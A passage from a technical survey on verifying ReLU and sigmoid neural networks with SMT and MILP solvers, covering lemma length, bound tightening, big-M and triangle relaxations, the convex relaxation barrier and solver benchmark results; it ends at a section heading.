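One proposal for adding new atoms to ordinary SMT solvers came in 2008 from Bjørner, de Moura and Dutertre, in *Accelerating lemma learning using joins*. They noted that most solvers used only the atoms in the given formula, and suggested trying both sides of a guess and keeping whatever follows from both. If one side implies x > 5 and the other x > 4, then x > 4 holds either way and can become a new atom. But the solver has to decide in advance what kind of fact to look for. In the absolute-value network,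 a search for bounds on single variables finds r₁ ≤ 1 and s₁ ≤ 1, which isn't enough. Searching for equalities or differences between two variables doesn't help either. Only a search over general linear inequalities, the broadest option the paper lists, finds the useful fact, r₁ + s₁ ≤ 1.

The difficulty is choosing which new atoms to add. A network with 300 neurons has 44,850 pairs, and each pair could have many inequalities, most of them useless for a given query. McMillan and colleagues warned of an explosion of irrelevant atoms and regarded the problem as open, as did Hadarean and colleagues six years later. MCSAT, a solver design that Monniaux describes, also assigns numbers to variables during the search and creates atoms from conflicts. It needs only a linear number of steps on diamonds. However, the solver has to keep deleting atoms it no longer needs, and it may never finish without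 some restriction on new atoms.

One can also change the formula instead of the solver. Monniaux reports that for diamond-like problems about program running time, researchers first computed limits on the time between pairs of points, then added them as constraints. This kept the solutions the same but made the formulas considerably easier to solve.

Diamonds can still be hard for a newly written solver. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an SMT solver written entirely by an AI agent. When the researchers told the agent about the diamond problem, it added a preprocessing step that looks for equalities common to both sides of an "or", and the solver then solved a family of diamonds instantly. This step wouldn't help with a ReLU, because the two sides of a ReLU, y = x and y = 0, have no equality in common.

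### Lemma length in trained networks

Trained networks lack the structure of the running example, so the bound of 2ᵏ lemmas doesn't carry over to them. But they also tend to produce long lemmas, for a related reason. Simplex explains a conflict by the bounds on the variables in one equation, and Dutertre and de Moura's method takes one bound per variable. The resulting lemma can be long even though no part of it is superfluous. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer of a collision-avoidance network sums 50 terms.

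To show that this sum can't be positive, the solver needs an upper limit on each of the 50 terms. For terms with negative weights, the limit follows from the fact that a ReLU's output is never below 0, which the solver can learn quickly. For each term with a positive weight, it needs an upper limit on a first-layer neuron's output, which it lacks until it chooses that neuron's phase. If half of the weights are positive, a lemma about this one sum includes at least 25 first-layer phases, so it excludes at most one in 2²⁵ (about 34 million) of the combinations of phases in that layer. Later layers are usually worse, since their terms depend on phases in all the layers before them.

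McMillan and colleagues add that the arithmetic solver often has several explanations for the same conflict and no good way to choose between them, even though the choice can change the running time exponentially. Long lemmas also give the Boolean engine little help in deciding which variable to guess next. Common heuristics start with variables that appeared in recent conflicts, which barely narrows the choice if each conflict involves most of the network.

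None of this proves that every query on a trained network needs exponentially many lemmas. If the input range is narrow enough, for example, most neurons stay in one phase across it, and few real choices remain. But the solver still has to establish those phases, and the natural way to do this is bound propagation.

### Why solvers tightened bounds sparingly

If a solver can derive that a neuron's sum x is at most −0.3, then x ≥ 0 is false and the neuron is inactive. The solver doesn't have to guess, and it needs no new atom because x ≥ 0 is already in the formula. Dutertre and de Moura describe how simplex can derive such bounds. Each equation expresses one variable in terms of others, so bounds on the others give a bound on that variable.

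Yet they recommend using only forms of propagation that take little computation. They tested three settings of Simplics, an earlier solver of theirs, on standard benchmarks with real arithmetic. Complete propagation took too much computation because it required extra pivots, and turning propagation off also worked poorly. A faster version that missed some consequences worked best. This makes sense for ordinary SMT problems, where the solver has to go through an equation for every new limit, and a limit helps only if it decides some atom.

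In a ReLU network, a tight enough bound can fix a ReLU's phase and avoid a case split. Katz and colleagues write that simplex implementations often use bound tightening sparingly, but that in ReLU networks the ReLUs it eliminates justify the extra computation. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) says that verifiers now commonly rely on algorithms that derive tighter bounds, and split only rarely.

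A general SMT solver could not have matched a specialised verifier simply by propagating more, because in the if-then-else encoding its propagation stalls at the first ReLU. If the ReLU's input x is at most 1, its output y is also at most 1 in either phase. But simplex passes limits through equations, and it has no equation between x and y until the Boolean engine chooses a phase. Until then, y has no upper limit, and neither does any sum in the next layer that includes y with a positive weight. A specialised verifier that uses interval arithmetic doesn't stall, because it applies max(0, x) directly to the limits on x.

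### The cost of exact arithmetic

Exact arithmetic is a separate handicap. It makes each step slower without changing the number of steps. In a pivot, simplex solves one equation for a different variable and substitutes the result into all the other equations. Take two weighted sums with three-digit weights:

- a = 0.317x + 0.482y
- b = 0.291x − 0.673y

Solving the first equation for x and substituting the result into the second gives b = (291/317)a − (353603/317000)y. After one pivot, the three-digit weights have produced a fraction with a six-digit numerator and denominator that can't be simplified. The numbers can keep growing with every pivot that brings in another equation. After 50 such pivots, they can have well over a hundred digits, while a 64-bit integer holds about 19.

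According to Monniaux, SMT solvers usually store a fraction as two machine integers and switch to a slower format only when the numbers no longer fit. Typical verification problems rarely require the switch, but solvers become very inefficient when they have to make it often. This is more of a problem for fully connected networks, and Katz and colleagues write that a large one can require millions of pivots. They used floating-point arithmetic in their own verifier and checked the accumulated rounding error at intervals, but acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

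Solvers could have avoided much of this computation without giving up exact answers. In the 2009 paper on floating-point computation, Monniaux first ran a fast, inexact simplex and noted which variables it had solved for at the end. An exact simplex then moved straight to the same arrangement, checked the result, and pivoted further if necessary. It needed no further pivots on 77% of 5,736 unsatisfiable problems from program verification. The method was also faster than Yices and Z3 on dense random problems with 100 inequalities and 50 variables, about the width of one layer in a collision-avoidance network. In the later survey, however, Monniaux mentions that linking SMT solvers to industrial linear-programming software gave disappointing results because of the overhead.

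Even so, faster arithmetic would not have made up for the number of lemmas, which doubles with each additional input in the running example. A solver with arithmetic ten times as fast could therefore handle about three more inputs, or six more ReLUs, in the same time. A thousandfold speed-up would add about 20 ReLUs.

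## Theory: why loose bounds disabled MILP solvers

An SMT solver leaves a neuron's output almost free until it has chosen that neuron's phase. A MILP solver should do better because its LP relaxation constrains every neuron from the start, but the solver can discard a branch early only if the relaxation's maximum is close enough to the true maximum. A few more splits may be enough to bring down a maximum that is slightly too high, but if it is a thousand times too high, the solver may have to keep splitting until it has fixed nearly every neuron's phase.

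The weakness of big-M encodings was in their bounds, not in branching itself. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that two specialised verifiers, Reluplex and the one by Ehlers, are also forms of branch and bound. In their framework, verifiers differ in how they pick the next branch, how they split it and how they bound the output inside it. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* describes big-M relaxations as often quite poor, which leads to weak bounds and slow solving.

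### From the big-M encoding to the triangle

In the one-variable encoding with symmetric limits, a neuron with sum x and output y has two constraints that contain the 0/1 variable a:

- y ≤ M·a
- y ≤ x + M·(1 − a)

The relaxation lets a take any value from 0 to 1. Adding the two constraints cancels a and gives 2y ≤ x + M, so

y ≤ (x + M)/2.

The relaxation allows outputs as large as (x + M)/2, because setting a = (x + M)/(2M) makes both upper bounds on y equal to that value. For example, with M = 1000 and x = 0, a is 0.5 and y can be 500, while the real neuron outputs 0.

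The two-variable encoding that Katz and colleagues gave to Gurobi has the same upper limit but a weaker lower limit, because its relaxation replaces y ≥ x with y ≥ 2x − M. When M is 1000, a neuron whose sum is 1 can output anything from 0 to 500.5.

The same elimination works with limits specific to each neuron. If x lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, the constraints are y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l·(1 − a). Multiplying the first by −l and the second by u, then adding them, cancels a again and leaves (u − l)·y ≤ u·(x − l), so

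y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, this inequality describes a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers proposed this relaxation, known as the triangle relaxation, for ReLU networks in 2017. All three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, so no smaller convex region can contain the graph between those limits. Substituting u = M and l = −M turns the formula back into (x + M)/2, so the big-M relaxation is also a triangle, but a very large one if M is large.

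The triangle is loosest at x = 0, where the real output is 0 and the relaxation allows −lu/(u − l):

| Limits on x | Largest y the relaxation allows at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 and 3 | 0.097 |
| −2 and 3 | 1.2 |
| −3 and 3 | 1.5 |
| −1000 and 1000 | 500 |

Symmetric limits can make the relaxation much looser even when M is small. A neuron whose sum lies between −0.1 and 3 is nearly always active, and those limits give a very thin triangle relaxation. Widening them to −3 and 3 makes the error at 0 about 15 times larger.

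### The running example with a large and a small M

In the network that adds up absolute values, each input xᵢ between −1 and 1 feeds two ReLUs with outputs rᵢ and sᵢ. The query is whether the total Y can reach 1.5k, and the true maximum is k. Before any branching, the relaxation gives rᵢ ≤ (xᵢ + M)/2 and sᵢ ≤ (−xᵢ + M)/2. When these are added, xᵢ cancels, so rᵢ + sᵢ is at most M and the bound on Y is kM.

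With M = 1000, the root bound is 1000k, and branching barely helps at first. If the solver fixes the ReLU on xᵢ as active, then rᵢ = xᵢ, but sᵢ can still be as large as (1000 − xᵢ)/2. The pair's total is then at most (1000 + xᵢ)/2, which is 500.5 when xᵢ = 1. Fixing the ReLU as inactive also leaves 500.5. The pair's contribution falls to 1 or less only when the phases of both neurons are fixed. The table gives the largest contribution from one input for several values of M. To answer UNSAT, the solver has to bring the average of these largest contributions over all inputs below 1.5.

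| M | Neither neuron fixed | One neuron fixed | Both neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | at most 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | at most 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 | at most 1 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 500.5 | at most 1 |

When M is 1000 and k is at most 333, any single unfixed neuron lets Y reach 1.5k. The solver therefore can't close a branch until it has fixed all 2k neurons, whatever order it chooses. That makes 2²ᵏ final branches, or about a million for k = 10. An SMT solver needs at least 2ᵏ lemmas for the same query, which is 1,024 for k = 10. On this network, a MILP solver with a large M and no other help can do much worse than an SMT solver.

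With M = 1, the root bound is k. This is below 1.5k, so the first linear program has no solution and the solver returns UNSAT without branching. That holds for any k, including k = 30, where an SMT solver needs more than a billion lemmas. Both values of M give an exact encoding with the same number of variables and constraints.

The slope of the triangle's upper edge matters as well as the limits. According to Bunel and colleagues, Reluplex uses a simpler relaxation with a flat top, y ≤ u. In the example, that lets Y reach 2k, so the verifier would have to split. Under the triangle, rᵢ can be close to 1 only if xᵢ is close to 1, and sᵢ only if xᵢ is close to −1. The linear program enforces both inequalities together, so rᵢ and sᵢ can't both be close to 1. A flat top at 1 is still far better than a triangle that allows 500.

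### Why presolve repairs one layer but not six

A commercial solver would avoid searching a million branches for k = 10 because it runs a presolve step before branching, which simplifies the problem and tightens its constants. One common presolve technique, probing, sets a 0/1 variable to 0 and to 1 in turn and keeps whatever follows in both cases. Here a = 0 gives r = 0, and a = 1 gives r = x, which is at most 1. Since r ≤ 1 in both cases, the solver can replace M with 1 in r ≤ M·a. In the other constraint, r ≤ x + M·(1 − a), M matters only when a = 0. Then r = 0 and x ≥ −1, so M = 1 is enough there too. With M = 1 in both constraints, the solver can settle the query at the root node, without branching.

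In a deeper network, the solver can repeat this layer by layer, using the limits on one layer's outputs to compute limits on the next layer's sums. This is interval arithmetic, and its systematic error is to treat each incoming value as if it could vary independently of the others, although they all depend on the same inputs.

A neuron that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, always outputs 0. But interval arithmetic uses only the fact that each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so it gives the difference a range from −1 to 1. Real networks rarely contain identical neurons, but neurons in the same layer share all their inputs, so their values usually can't all be extreme at once.

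The error compounds with depth. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the biases are zero, and the positive weights into each neuron add up to 5 (for example, 25 weights averaging 0.2). The upper bound on a first-layer sum is then 5. An unstable ReLU can output anything from 0 to its upper bound, so interval arithmetic computes the next layer's upper bound by setting every positively weighted neuron to its maximum and every negatively weighted one to 0. The bound grows fivefold with each layer, reaching 25 in the second and 15,625 in the sixth.

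If the negative weights add up to −5, the lower limits grow at the same rate. A sixth-layer neuron then has limits of −15,625 and 15,625, and its triangle allows an output of about 7,800 when the sum is 0. The solver computes these constants separately for each neuron, yet in the last layer they are looser than a guess of M = 1000 would have been. They are still safe, whereas a guess might be too small. The weights here are illustrative, but the limits grow exponentially with the number of layers whenever the positive weights add up to more than 1.

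Loose bounds in the last hidden layer affect the output most directly, because those neurons feed it. If the phase of one of these neurons is not yet fixed and its output weight is positive, the relaxed output can rise by thousands. An unfixed neuron in an earlier layer has a smaller error, but the weights multiply that error on the way to the output unless the phases already chosen in later layers block it.

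Linear programs give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic but take longer. Each neuron needs two, one to maximise its weighted sum over the relaxation and one to minimise it. Ehlers repeats this step, using the bounds from each round to build tighter triangles for the next. The method also adds the query's constraints, so the bounds only have to hold for inputs that might violate the property, which can make them tighter still. For the difference of two identical ReLUs, the range narrows from ±1 to ±½ because the triangles preserve some of the ReLUs' shared dependence on x. A network with 300 ReLUs needs 600 linear programs per round, which is few enough to be practical.

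### Stable neurons

The bounds also determine how many neurons the solver has to branch on. If a neuron's bounds already fix its phase, the neuron is stable and needs no 0/1 variable. It also needs no triangle, so it adds no error of its own to the relaxation. Each stable neuron halves the number of possible phase patterns.

Loose bounds can prevent a solver from detecting that a neuron is stable. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, but interval arithmetic bounds it between −4 and 6. The solver then treats the neuron as undecided and adds a triangle relaxation that allows an output of 2.4 at a sum of 0, which is outside the true range. It may also branch on the neuron's phase, even though only one phase is possible. The loose relaxation then loosens the bounds in the next layer, so the solver misses more stable neurons there.

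*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a network of 692 ReLUs that recognises handwritten digits. Each query let every pixel change by up to a tenth of its full range. With ordinary training, bounds fixed the phase of 27.8% of the ReLUs on average, leaving about 500 to branch on. Training the same architecture with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, raised that share to 73.1%, leaving about 190. Using a big-M encoding with neuron-specific bounds for both networks, Gurobi solved 21 of 100 queries on the first and 70 of 100 on the second within 30 minutes. The penalty also set more weights to exactly zero (4% instead of 0.3%), so stability may not explain the whole difference. Still, the two networks had the same size and similar accuracy, so the number of ReLUs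 is a poor guide to difficulty.

The width of the input range matters just as much. A query about small changes to one image starts with narrow bounds, but one of the aircraft properties in Katz et al. covers every distance from 0 to 60,760 feet and every angle between the two aircraft. Its bounds are already wide at the input, so few neurons are likely to be stable.

### How a large M corrupts the arithmetic

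A large M can also make the answer wrong. MILP solvers use floating-point numbers, so they accept a 0/1 variable that is only approximately whole. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives a default integrality tolerance of 10⁻⁵, so a = 0.00001 counts as 0. If M is 10⁶, the constraint y ≤ M·a then becomes y ≤ 10, and a neuron that the solver has recorded as inactive can output as much as 10.

Gurobi's documentation illustrates numerical trouble with a constraint of the same form whose coefficient is 10⁶. The effect is well known in other applications of MILP, such as models of pipe networks, where a closed pipe may carry a small flow. The *IntegralityFocus* page calls it "trickle flow" when a quantity that should be zero takes a non-trivial value.

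In the running example, the leak is big enough to change the answer from UNSAT, which is correct, to SAT. With M = 10⁶, the solver can set every input to 0 and every 0/1 variable a to 0.0000015. The constraints then allow each rᵢ to be 1.5, so Y reaches 1.5k. These values of a are within the tolerance, so the solver can accept the solution and return SAT, possibly at the root, without branching. Running the real network on the all-zero input gives Y = 0 and exposes the mistake, but the user still has no proof of the property.

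The largest leak is M times the tolerance, so it shrinks to 0.01 when M is 1000 and to 0.00001 when M is 1. A stricter tolerance also reduces it. Neither change removes rounding errors completely, so the solver can still answer a query incorrectly if the true maximum is very close to the threshold.

A modeller without tight bounds can't safely choose a smaller M, because the encoding might then exclude valid inputs. The very large M that Katz and colleagues used avoids that risk but is close to the worst choice for branch and bound.

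### The limit of tight bounds

Even exact limits would not have made these queries easy in general. The difference of two identical ReLUs is always 0. With the exact limits −1 and 1 on x, each triangle is the smallest convex region for its neuron, but at x = 0 the relaxation still lets one ReLU output ½ while the other outputs 0, giving a difference of ½. With M = 1000, it would allow a difference of 500. Good limits therefore remove nearly all of the error in this example, and the rest comes from relaxing each neuron separately.

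Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured this remaining error. For networks that classify images, they solved linear programs for every hidden neuron to compute the tightest limits that triangles can give. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with those of a MILP verifier that had an hour per problem, and with attacks, which search for violating inputs but can't prove that none exists. The table covers three versions of a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. An image counts as unsafe if some allowed change makes the network misclassify it.

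| Training | Largest change per pixel | Images shown to be unsafe | Images MILP could not prove safe | Images triangles could not prove safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% |
| To suit a linear relaxation | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

For the network with ordinary training, at least 17% of the images were proved safe by the MILP verifier but not by the best triangle relaxation. These proofs needed something beyond the relaxation, such as branching. The verifier could not decide another 28% of the images within an hour each, even though the network had only 200 hidden neurons. Training the network to suit a relaxation almost eliminated the difference between the two methods, so the relaxation's error depends heavily on the weights.

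Salman and colleagues call this limit on triangle-based methods the convex relaxation barrier. They name three sources of error: the method relaxes each neuron over its own range and so loses the relationships between neurons in the same layer, loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones, and every unstable neuron adds error.

Part of the error comes from describing a neuron only by its sum. Anderson and colleagues consider a ReLU applied to x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the sum ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the sum is −0.5 and the real output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.25. The inequality y ≤ 0.5·x₂ excludes that value and is true for every allowed input. It holds because x₁ is at most 1, so the sum is at most x₂ − 0.5, which never exceeds 0.5·x₂ in this range. The triangle can't express this inequality because its bounds on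 y depend only on the sum, not on the individual inputs.

This error grows with the number of inputs. Take a neuron that adds 50 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and set half of them to 1 and half to −1. The sum is 0, and its limits are −50 and 50, so the triangle allows an output of 25. The smallest convex region over all 50 inputs allows only 0 at that point. The number of inequalities needed to describe such a region can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues found a way to pick out the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a solver can add inequalities as needed instead of listing them all.

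*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) used similar inequalities without 0/1 variables. Its fast method proved more images safe than the best possible triangle-based method, so the barrier is specific to triangles. But each inequality still covers only one neuron, so they don't help with two identical ReLUs of a single input x, where the triangle is already the smallest region for each neuron.

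Relaxing several neurons together helps there, because the constraint that both outputs are equal removes the whole error. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that this can't make relaxations exact for every network, even if the relaxation uses the smallest convex region for each whole layer. They also proved that the error can be arbitrarily large. Both results hold for relaxations that span any fixed number of layers.

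One example network has two inputs and a first layer of two ReLUs with outputs u₁ and u₂. The layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any set of linear constraints that allows the first two points also allows the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The true minimum of this expression is 1, but its value at (1, 1) is 0, so a linear relaxation can't prove that the output stays above 0.5. Once a solver splits on both first-layer neurons and fixes their phases, the relaxation gives a minimum of at least 1 in every branch, which proves the bound.

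## Benchmark tests of SMT solvers on small saturating networks

The lemma-counting argument proves that some networks require an SMT solver to check exponentially many cases, but it doesn't show how large a trained network can get before solvers fail. Pulina and Tacchella set out to measure this limit. In 2010 they had verified a network with three hidden neurons using their own abstraction-refinement tool and one solver, HySAT. Over the next two years they ran the same kind of problem on a range of SMT solvers.

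### The 2011 and 2012 evaluations

In *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, Pulina and Tacchella (2011) expressed each safety question about a multi-layer perceptron (a fully connected feed-forward network) as a Boolean combination of linear constraints, which required a piecewise approximation of any sigmoid. The paper cites descriptions of HySAT, MathSAT and CVC3, and Dutertre and de Moura's simplex method. Pulina and Tacchella concluded that the formulas were hard for the best solvers of the time, and that this limited verification of such networks in practice.

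Pulina and Tacchella later published a longer evaluation, *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks*, which presented network verification to solver developers as a new application. One case study was a network for a robot arm. According to *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, it took the positions and velocities of the joints and predicted internal forces and torques, with contributions from gravity, Coriolis forces and the arm's inertia. The 2010 network had predicted the position of the arm's tip from its joint angles, which can be calculated exactly without a network. The forces are much harder to work out by hand, so the new case study was closer to a real use of machine learning.

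The properties also became more demanding. The 2010 work had covered only global invariance, which means that the output stays between two fixed limits for every input in a given range. A user can guarantee that much without a proof, by clamping the output to the limits. Leofante and colleagues list two of the properties that the 2012 paper added:

- Local invariance concerns the inputs near a known example, and requires the network's output to stay near the output for that example.
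- Global sensitivity, in the usual sense of the term, limits how much the outputs can differ between any two inputs that are close together.

A direct encoding of global sensitivity has to compare two runs of the network, so the formula contains every neuron twice. For a network with 20 hidden neurons, the formula has 40 activation functions.

Accounts of the size limit differ slightly. Leofante and colleagues, who include Pulina and Tacchella, say the networks in this early work had tens of activation functions. Katz and colleagues cite the 2010 and 2012 papers for a limit of 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer, but they attribute that limit to dedicated tools and say general-purpose solvers couldn't verify deep networks at all. Later papers cite the 2012 evaluation for a limit of 20 hidden neurons when an SMT solver receives the whole network as one formula.

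### How the approximation affects the size limit

A network of only 20 neurons can create a large search problem when each sigmoid is approximated in pieces. Grundt and colleagues used 34 pieces per neuron, which gives 34²⁰, or about 4 × 10³⁰, combinations for 20 neurons. That is roughly the number of phase patterns of 102 ReLUs. Halving the width of the boxes multiplies the number of combinations by about 580,000.

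Larger networks may also need a finer approximation. The sigmoid rises by about 0.12 between x = 0 and x = 0.5, so a box of that width lets a neuron's output be wrong by up to 0.12. If 20 such neurons feed the network's output with weights of 1, their errors can add up to nearly 2.5. If the property holds with a margin of 0.1, the solver would need boxes no more than 0.005 high to prove it, since 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so boxes of that height are 0.02 wide, and covering the range from −8 to 8 takes 802 pieces per neuron. With 10 neurons instead of 20, 402 pieces per neuron would be enough.

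This is a worst case, with every neuron on the steepest part of its curve, but it shows that a larger network can make the query harder both by adding neurons and by requiring more pieces for each one. A size limit such as 20 neurons therefore depends on how fine the approximation was and how narrowly the property held. With a coarser approximation, the same solver might have finished on larger networks but returned more spurious counterexamples. A solver benchmark still counts a spurious counterexample as a correct answer to the formula, even though it doesn't show whether the property holds for the network.

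### What became of the challenge

Shared benchmark problems had helped SMT research before. Researchers released a standard input format in July 2004. By the first SMT competition in summer 2005, 12 solvers could read it, and there were more than 1,300 benchmark problems. A set of hard network queries might have given developers a similar reason to improve their solvers.

The 2012 problems don't seem to have become a standard test. In 2018, Leofante and colleagues wrote that, apart from the MNIST images of handwritten digits, most papers on network verification still used their own case studies, and called for a shared library of benchmarks. The one that later emerged mainly served developers of specialised tools. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a common language for properties, VNN-LIB, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, and says that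 more than a dozen dedicated verifiers support this workflow.

By 2018, Pulina and Tacchella themselves had come to doubt that general-purpose solvers would verify complex modern networks. In a survey with Leofante and Narodytska, they recommended building tools around the structure of the network. They attributed the large search space to the millions of parameters in these networks, which is only partly right. The parameters are fixed during a query, so they make the arithmetic heavier, but the cases the solver has to search come from neurons whose phase is undecided.

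### A repeat with newer solvers

Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina returned to the question in 2023 with *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, writing that the last comparison of SMT solvers on neural networks was more than ten years old. They trained their electric-motor networks on 185 hours of sensor recordings. Three of the five architectures had a single hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and the other two had two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 or 32 and 16 neurons. They trained each architecture with ReLUs, with logistic sigmoids and with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

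Each query tested whether changing every input by at most ε could change some output by δ or more. Three values of ε (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and two of δ (0.1 and 1) gave six queries per architecture and 30 per activation function. The solvers ran with default settings and a one-hour limit per query. Z3 and Yices2 could not handle the exponential function, so they received only the ReLU queries.

| Activation | Queries | MathSAT | CVC5 | Z3 | Yices2 |
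|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 30 | 29 | 29 | 26 | 26 |
| Logistic | 30 | 7 | 0 | not supported | not supported |
| Tanh | 30 | 0 | 0 | not supported | not supported |

The ReLU results look much better than those of 2012, but much of the difference could be because the computers were newer, because each ReLU has only two phases, or because the properties concerned small regions around one input. The results therefore don't measure how much solvers improved over the decade.

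The solving rate also includes many easy queries. All 15 ReLU queries with δ = 0.1 were SAT, and all four solvers answered every one. Z3 and Yices2 never needed more than 0.2 seconds. Even with ε = 0.001, the solvers found an output change of at least 0.1 in all five networks, at least a hundred times the change in any input. That is surprisingly steep for accurate networks trained on normalised data. The queries may have measured the change from a value slightly different from the network's own output. In that case, the unchanged input could already count as a violation, and the queries may have tested very little.

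The solvers proved 14 of the 15 properties with δ = 1, and all ten timeouts in the ReLU tests occurred on these queries. They were harder because nearly all of them were UNSAT. The property was loose, since a change of 1 is at least half of the normalised range. Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina write that queries with higher ε and δ were generally harder, but this is misleading for δ, because a larger δ weakens the property and should make it easier to prove.

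### What made the ReLU queries hard

UNSAT queries took much longer to solve when the input range was wider. On the network with 64 neurons and δ = 1, MathSAT took 0.07 seconds for ε = 0.001, 8.4 seconds for ε = 0.01 and 2,891 seconds for ε = 0.1. The running time grew by a factor of about 40,000 even though the weights and the number of ReLUs stayed the same. This is probably because a narrow range leaves most neurons stable, which an SMT solver can work out directly when there is only one hidden layer.

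Sixty-four ReLUs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ phase patterns, and checking a million per second would take more than 500,000 years. The slowest of these proofs, by MathSAT, took 48 minutes, so stable neurons and theory lemmas must have ruled out nearly all of the patterns, many at a time.

Nine of the ten timeouts came from the widest range, ε = 0.1. The table gives the running times in seconds for the five queries with this range and δ = 1.

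| Hidden neurons | MathSAT | CVC5 | Z3 | Yices2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.6 | 7.6 | timeout | 7.6 |
| 16 + 8 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 32 | 183 | 254 | timeout | timeout |
| 64 | 2,891 | 2,923 | timeout | timeout |
| 32 + 16 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |

On the one-layer networks, MathSAT became about 40 times slower when the number of neurons doubled from 16 to 32, and about 16 times slower again when it doubled to 64. The last success came close to the limit of 3,600 seconds, so a network with 64 neurons, which is tiny by modern standards, was about the largest that any of these solvers could handle at this range.

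Depth seems to matter too, but the evidence is mixed. The network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons has fewer neurons than the one with a single layer of 64, yet all four solvers took longer on it to prove the property for δ = 1 at ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1, it was the only network that none of them solved. This fits the theory that an SMT solver's bound propagation stalls at the first layer of undecided ReLUs. But the network with layers of 16 and 8 was barely harder than the one with a single layer of 16, and Z3 solved it in about a second, though it timed out on the smaller network. Only one network was trained per architecture, so differences in weights could explain any of these comparisons. Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina found no clear sign of whether the number of neurons or the number of layers matters more.

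### What a comparison of solvers can establish

Testing several solvers on the same formulas helps show whether a slow result comes from the problem itself or from one solver's heuristics. In the 2023 results for the 64-neuron network with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, Yices2 found a violation in 0.04 seconds, while MathSAT took almost nine minutes. On the network with 32 and 16 neurons, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 1, MathSAT needed 0.18 seconds for a proof that took Yices2 nine minutes. Heuristics can thus change the running time by a factor of thousands, and neither solver is consistently faster. But all four solvers timed out on the widest query for the 32 + 16 network, and none could prove the 64-neuron property at that range in less than 48 minutes.

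All four programs belong to solver families that share Dutertre and de Moura's simplex core, and all four were tested with the same encoding, so the timeouts don't show that the problem itself was too hard. The 2023 researchers used a plain if-then-else encoding rather than an optimised one because they wanted to measure solvers as a user would find them. That was sensible for their purpose, but the tests don't show whether adding limits on each neuron to the same formulas would have prevented the timeouts.

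Pulina and Tacchella's earlier comparisons have the same difficulty, and the approximation is another possible cause of failure. If several solvers fail on a network of 20 sigmoids, the cause could be the network, the number of pieces per neuron, or the method the solvers share. Separating these would require changing only the approximation while keeping the network and property fixed, or running a solver of a different design on the same query.

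### Exact sigmoids

The logistic queries in the 2023 tests used the exact function, with its exponential, instead of the approximation. This removed the choice of pieces from the encoding, but the solvers did far worse than on ReLUs. CVC5 solved none of the 30 queries. MathSAT solved seven, all UNSAT and all with δ = 1. Six were on the networks with 16 neurons or with 16 and 8, and one was on the network with 32.

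MathSAT's times suggest a different kind of difficulty from that of the ReLU networks:

| Hidden neurons, with δ = 1 | ε | ReLU | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.04 s | 2.4 s |
| 16 | 0.1 | 4.6 s | 6.1 s |
| 16 + 8 | 0.001 | 0.06 s | 209 s |
| 16 + 8 | 0.1 | 5.1 s | 796 s |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.05 s | 1,475 s |
| 32 | 0.1 | 183 s | timeout |

Narrowing the input range from 0.1 to 0.001 made the ReLU queries about 90 to 4,000 times faster. The logistic queries that MathSAT could solve at both ranges became only about three or four times faster. A ReLU can become linear over a narrow range, but a sigmoid stays curved, so the solver still has to reason about the exponential.

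None of the logistic queries with δ = 0.1 produced an answer. If they are satisfiable, as the corresponding ReLU queries are, exact arithmetic may be part of the reason. The logistic function of any nonzero fraction is irrational, so a solver that stores numbers as fractions can't represent the exact neuron values in a counterexample. This would make SAT answers unusually hard to reach, although they were the easier ones for ReLUs. The solver can still prove UNSAT by bounding the curve with lines above and below it.

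The same three researchers also tested SMT solvers on image-processing networks with non-linear activations (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, 2023, *Verifying Neural Networks with SMT*). Grundt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recent verification methods could handle between 20 and 300 nodes, depending on the activation function and the approximation. General-purpose SMT solvers are still used for neural controllers, where the query has to include the machine that the network controls. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call this a natural formulation of the problem and cite work that encodes the network and its surroundings as a single system of constraints for an SMT solver.

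## Case study: checking a neural controller in closed loop with iSAT3

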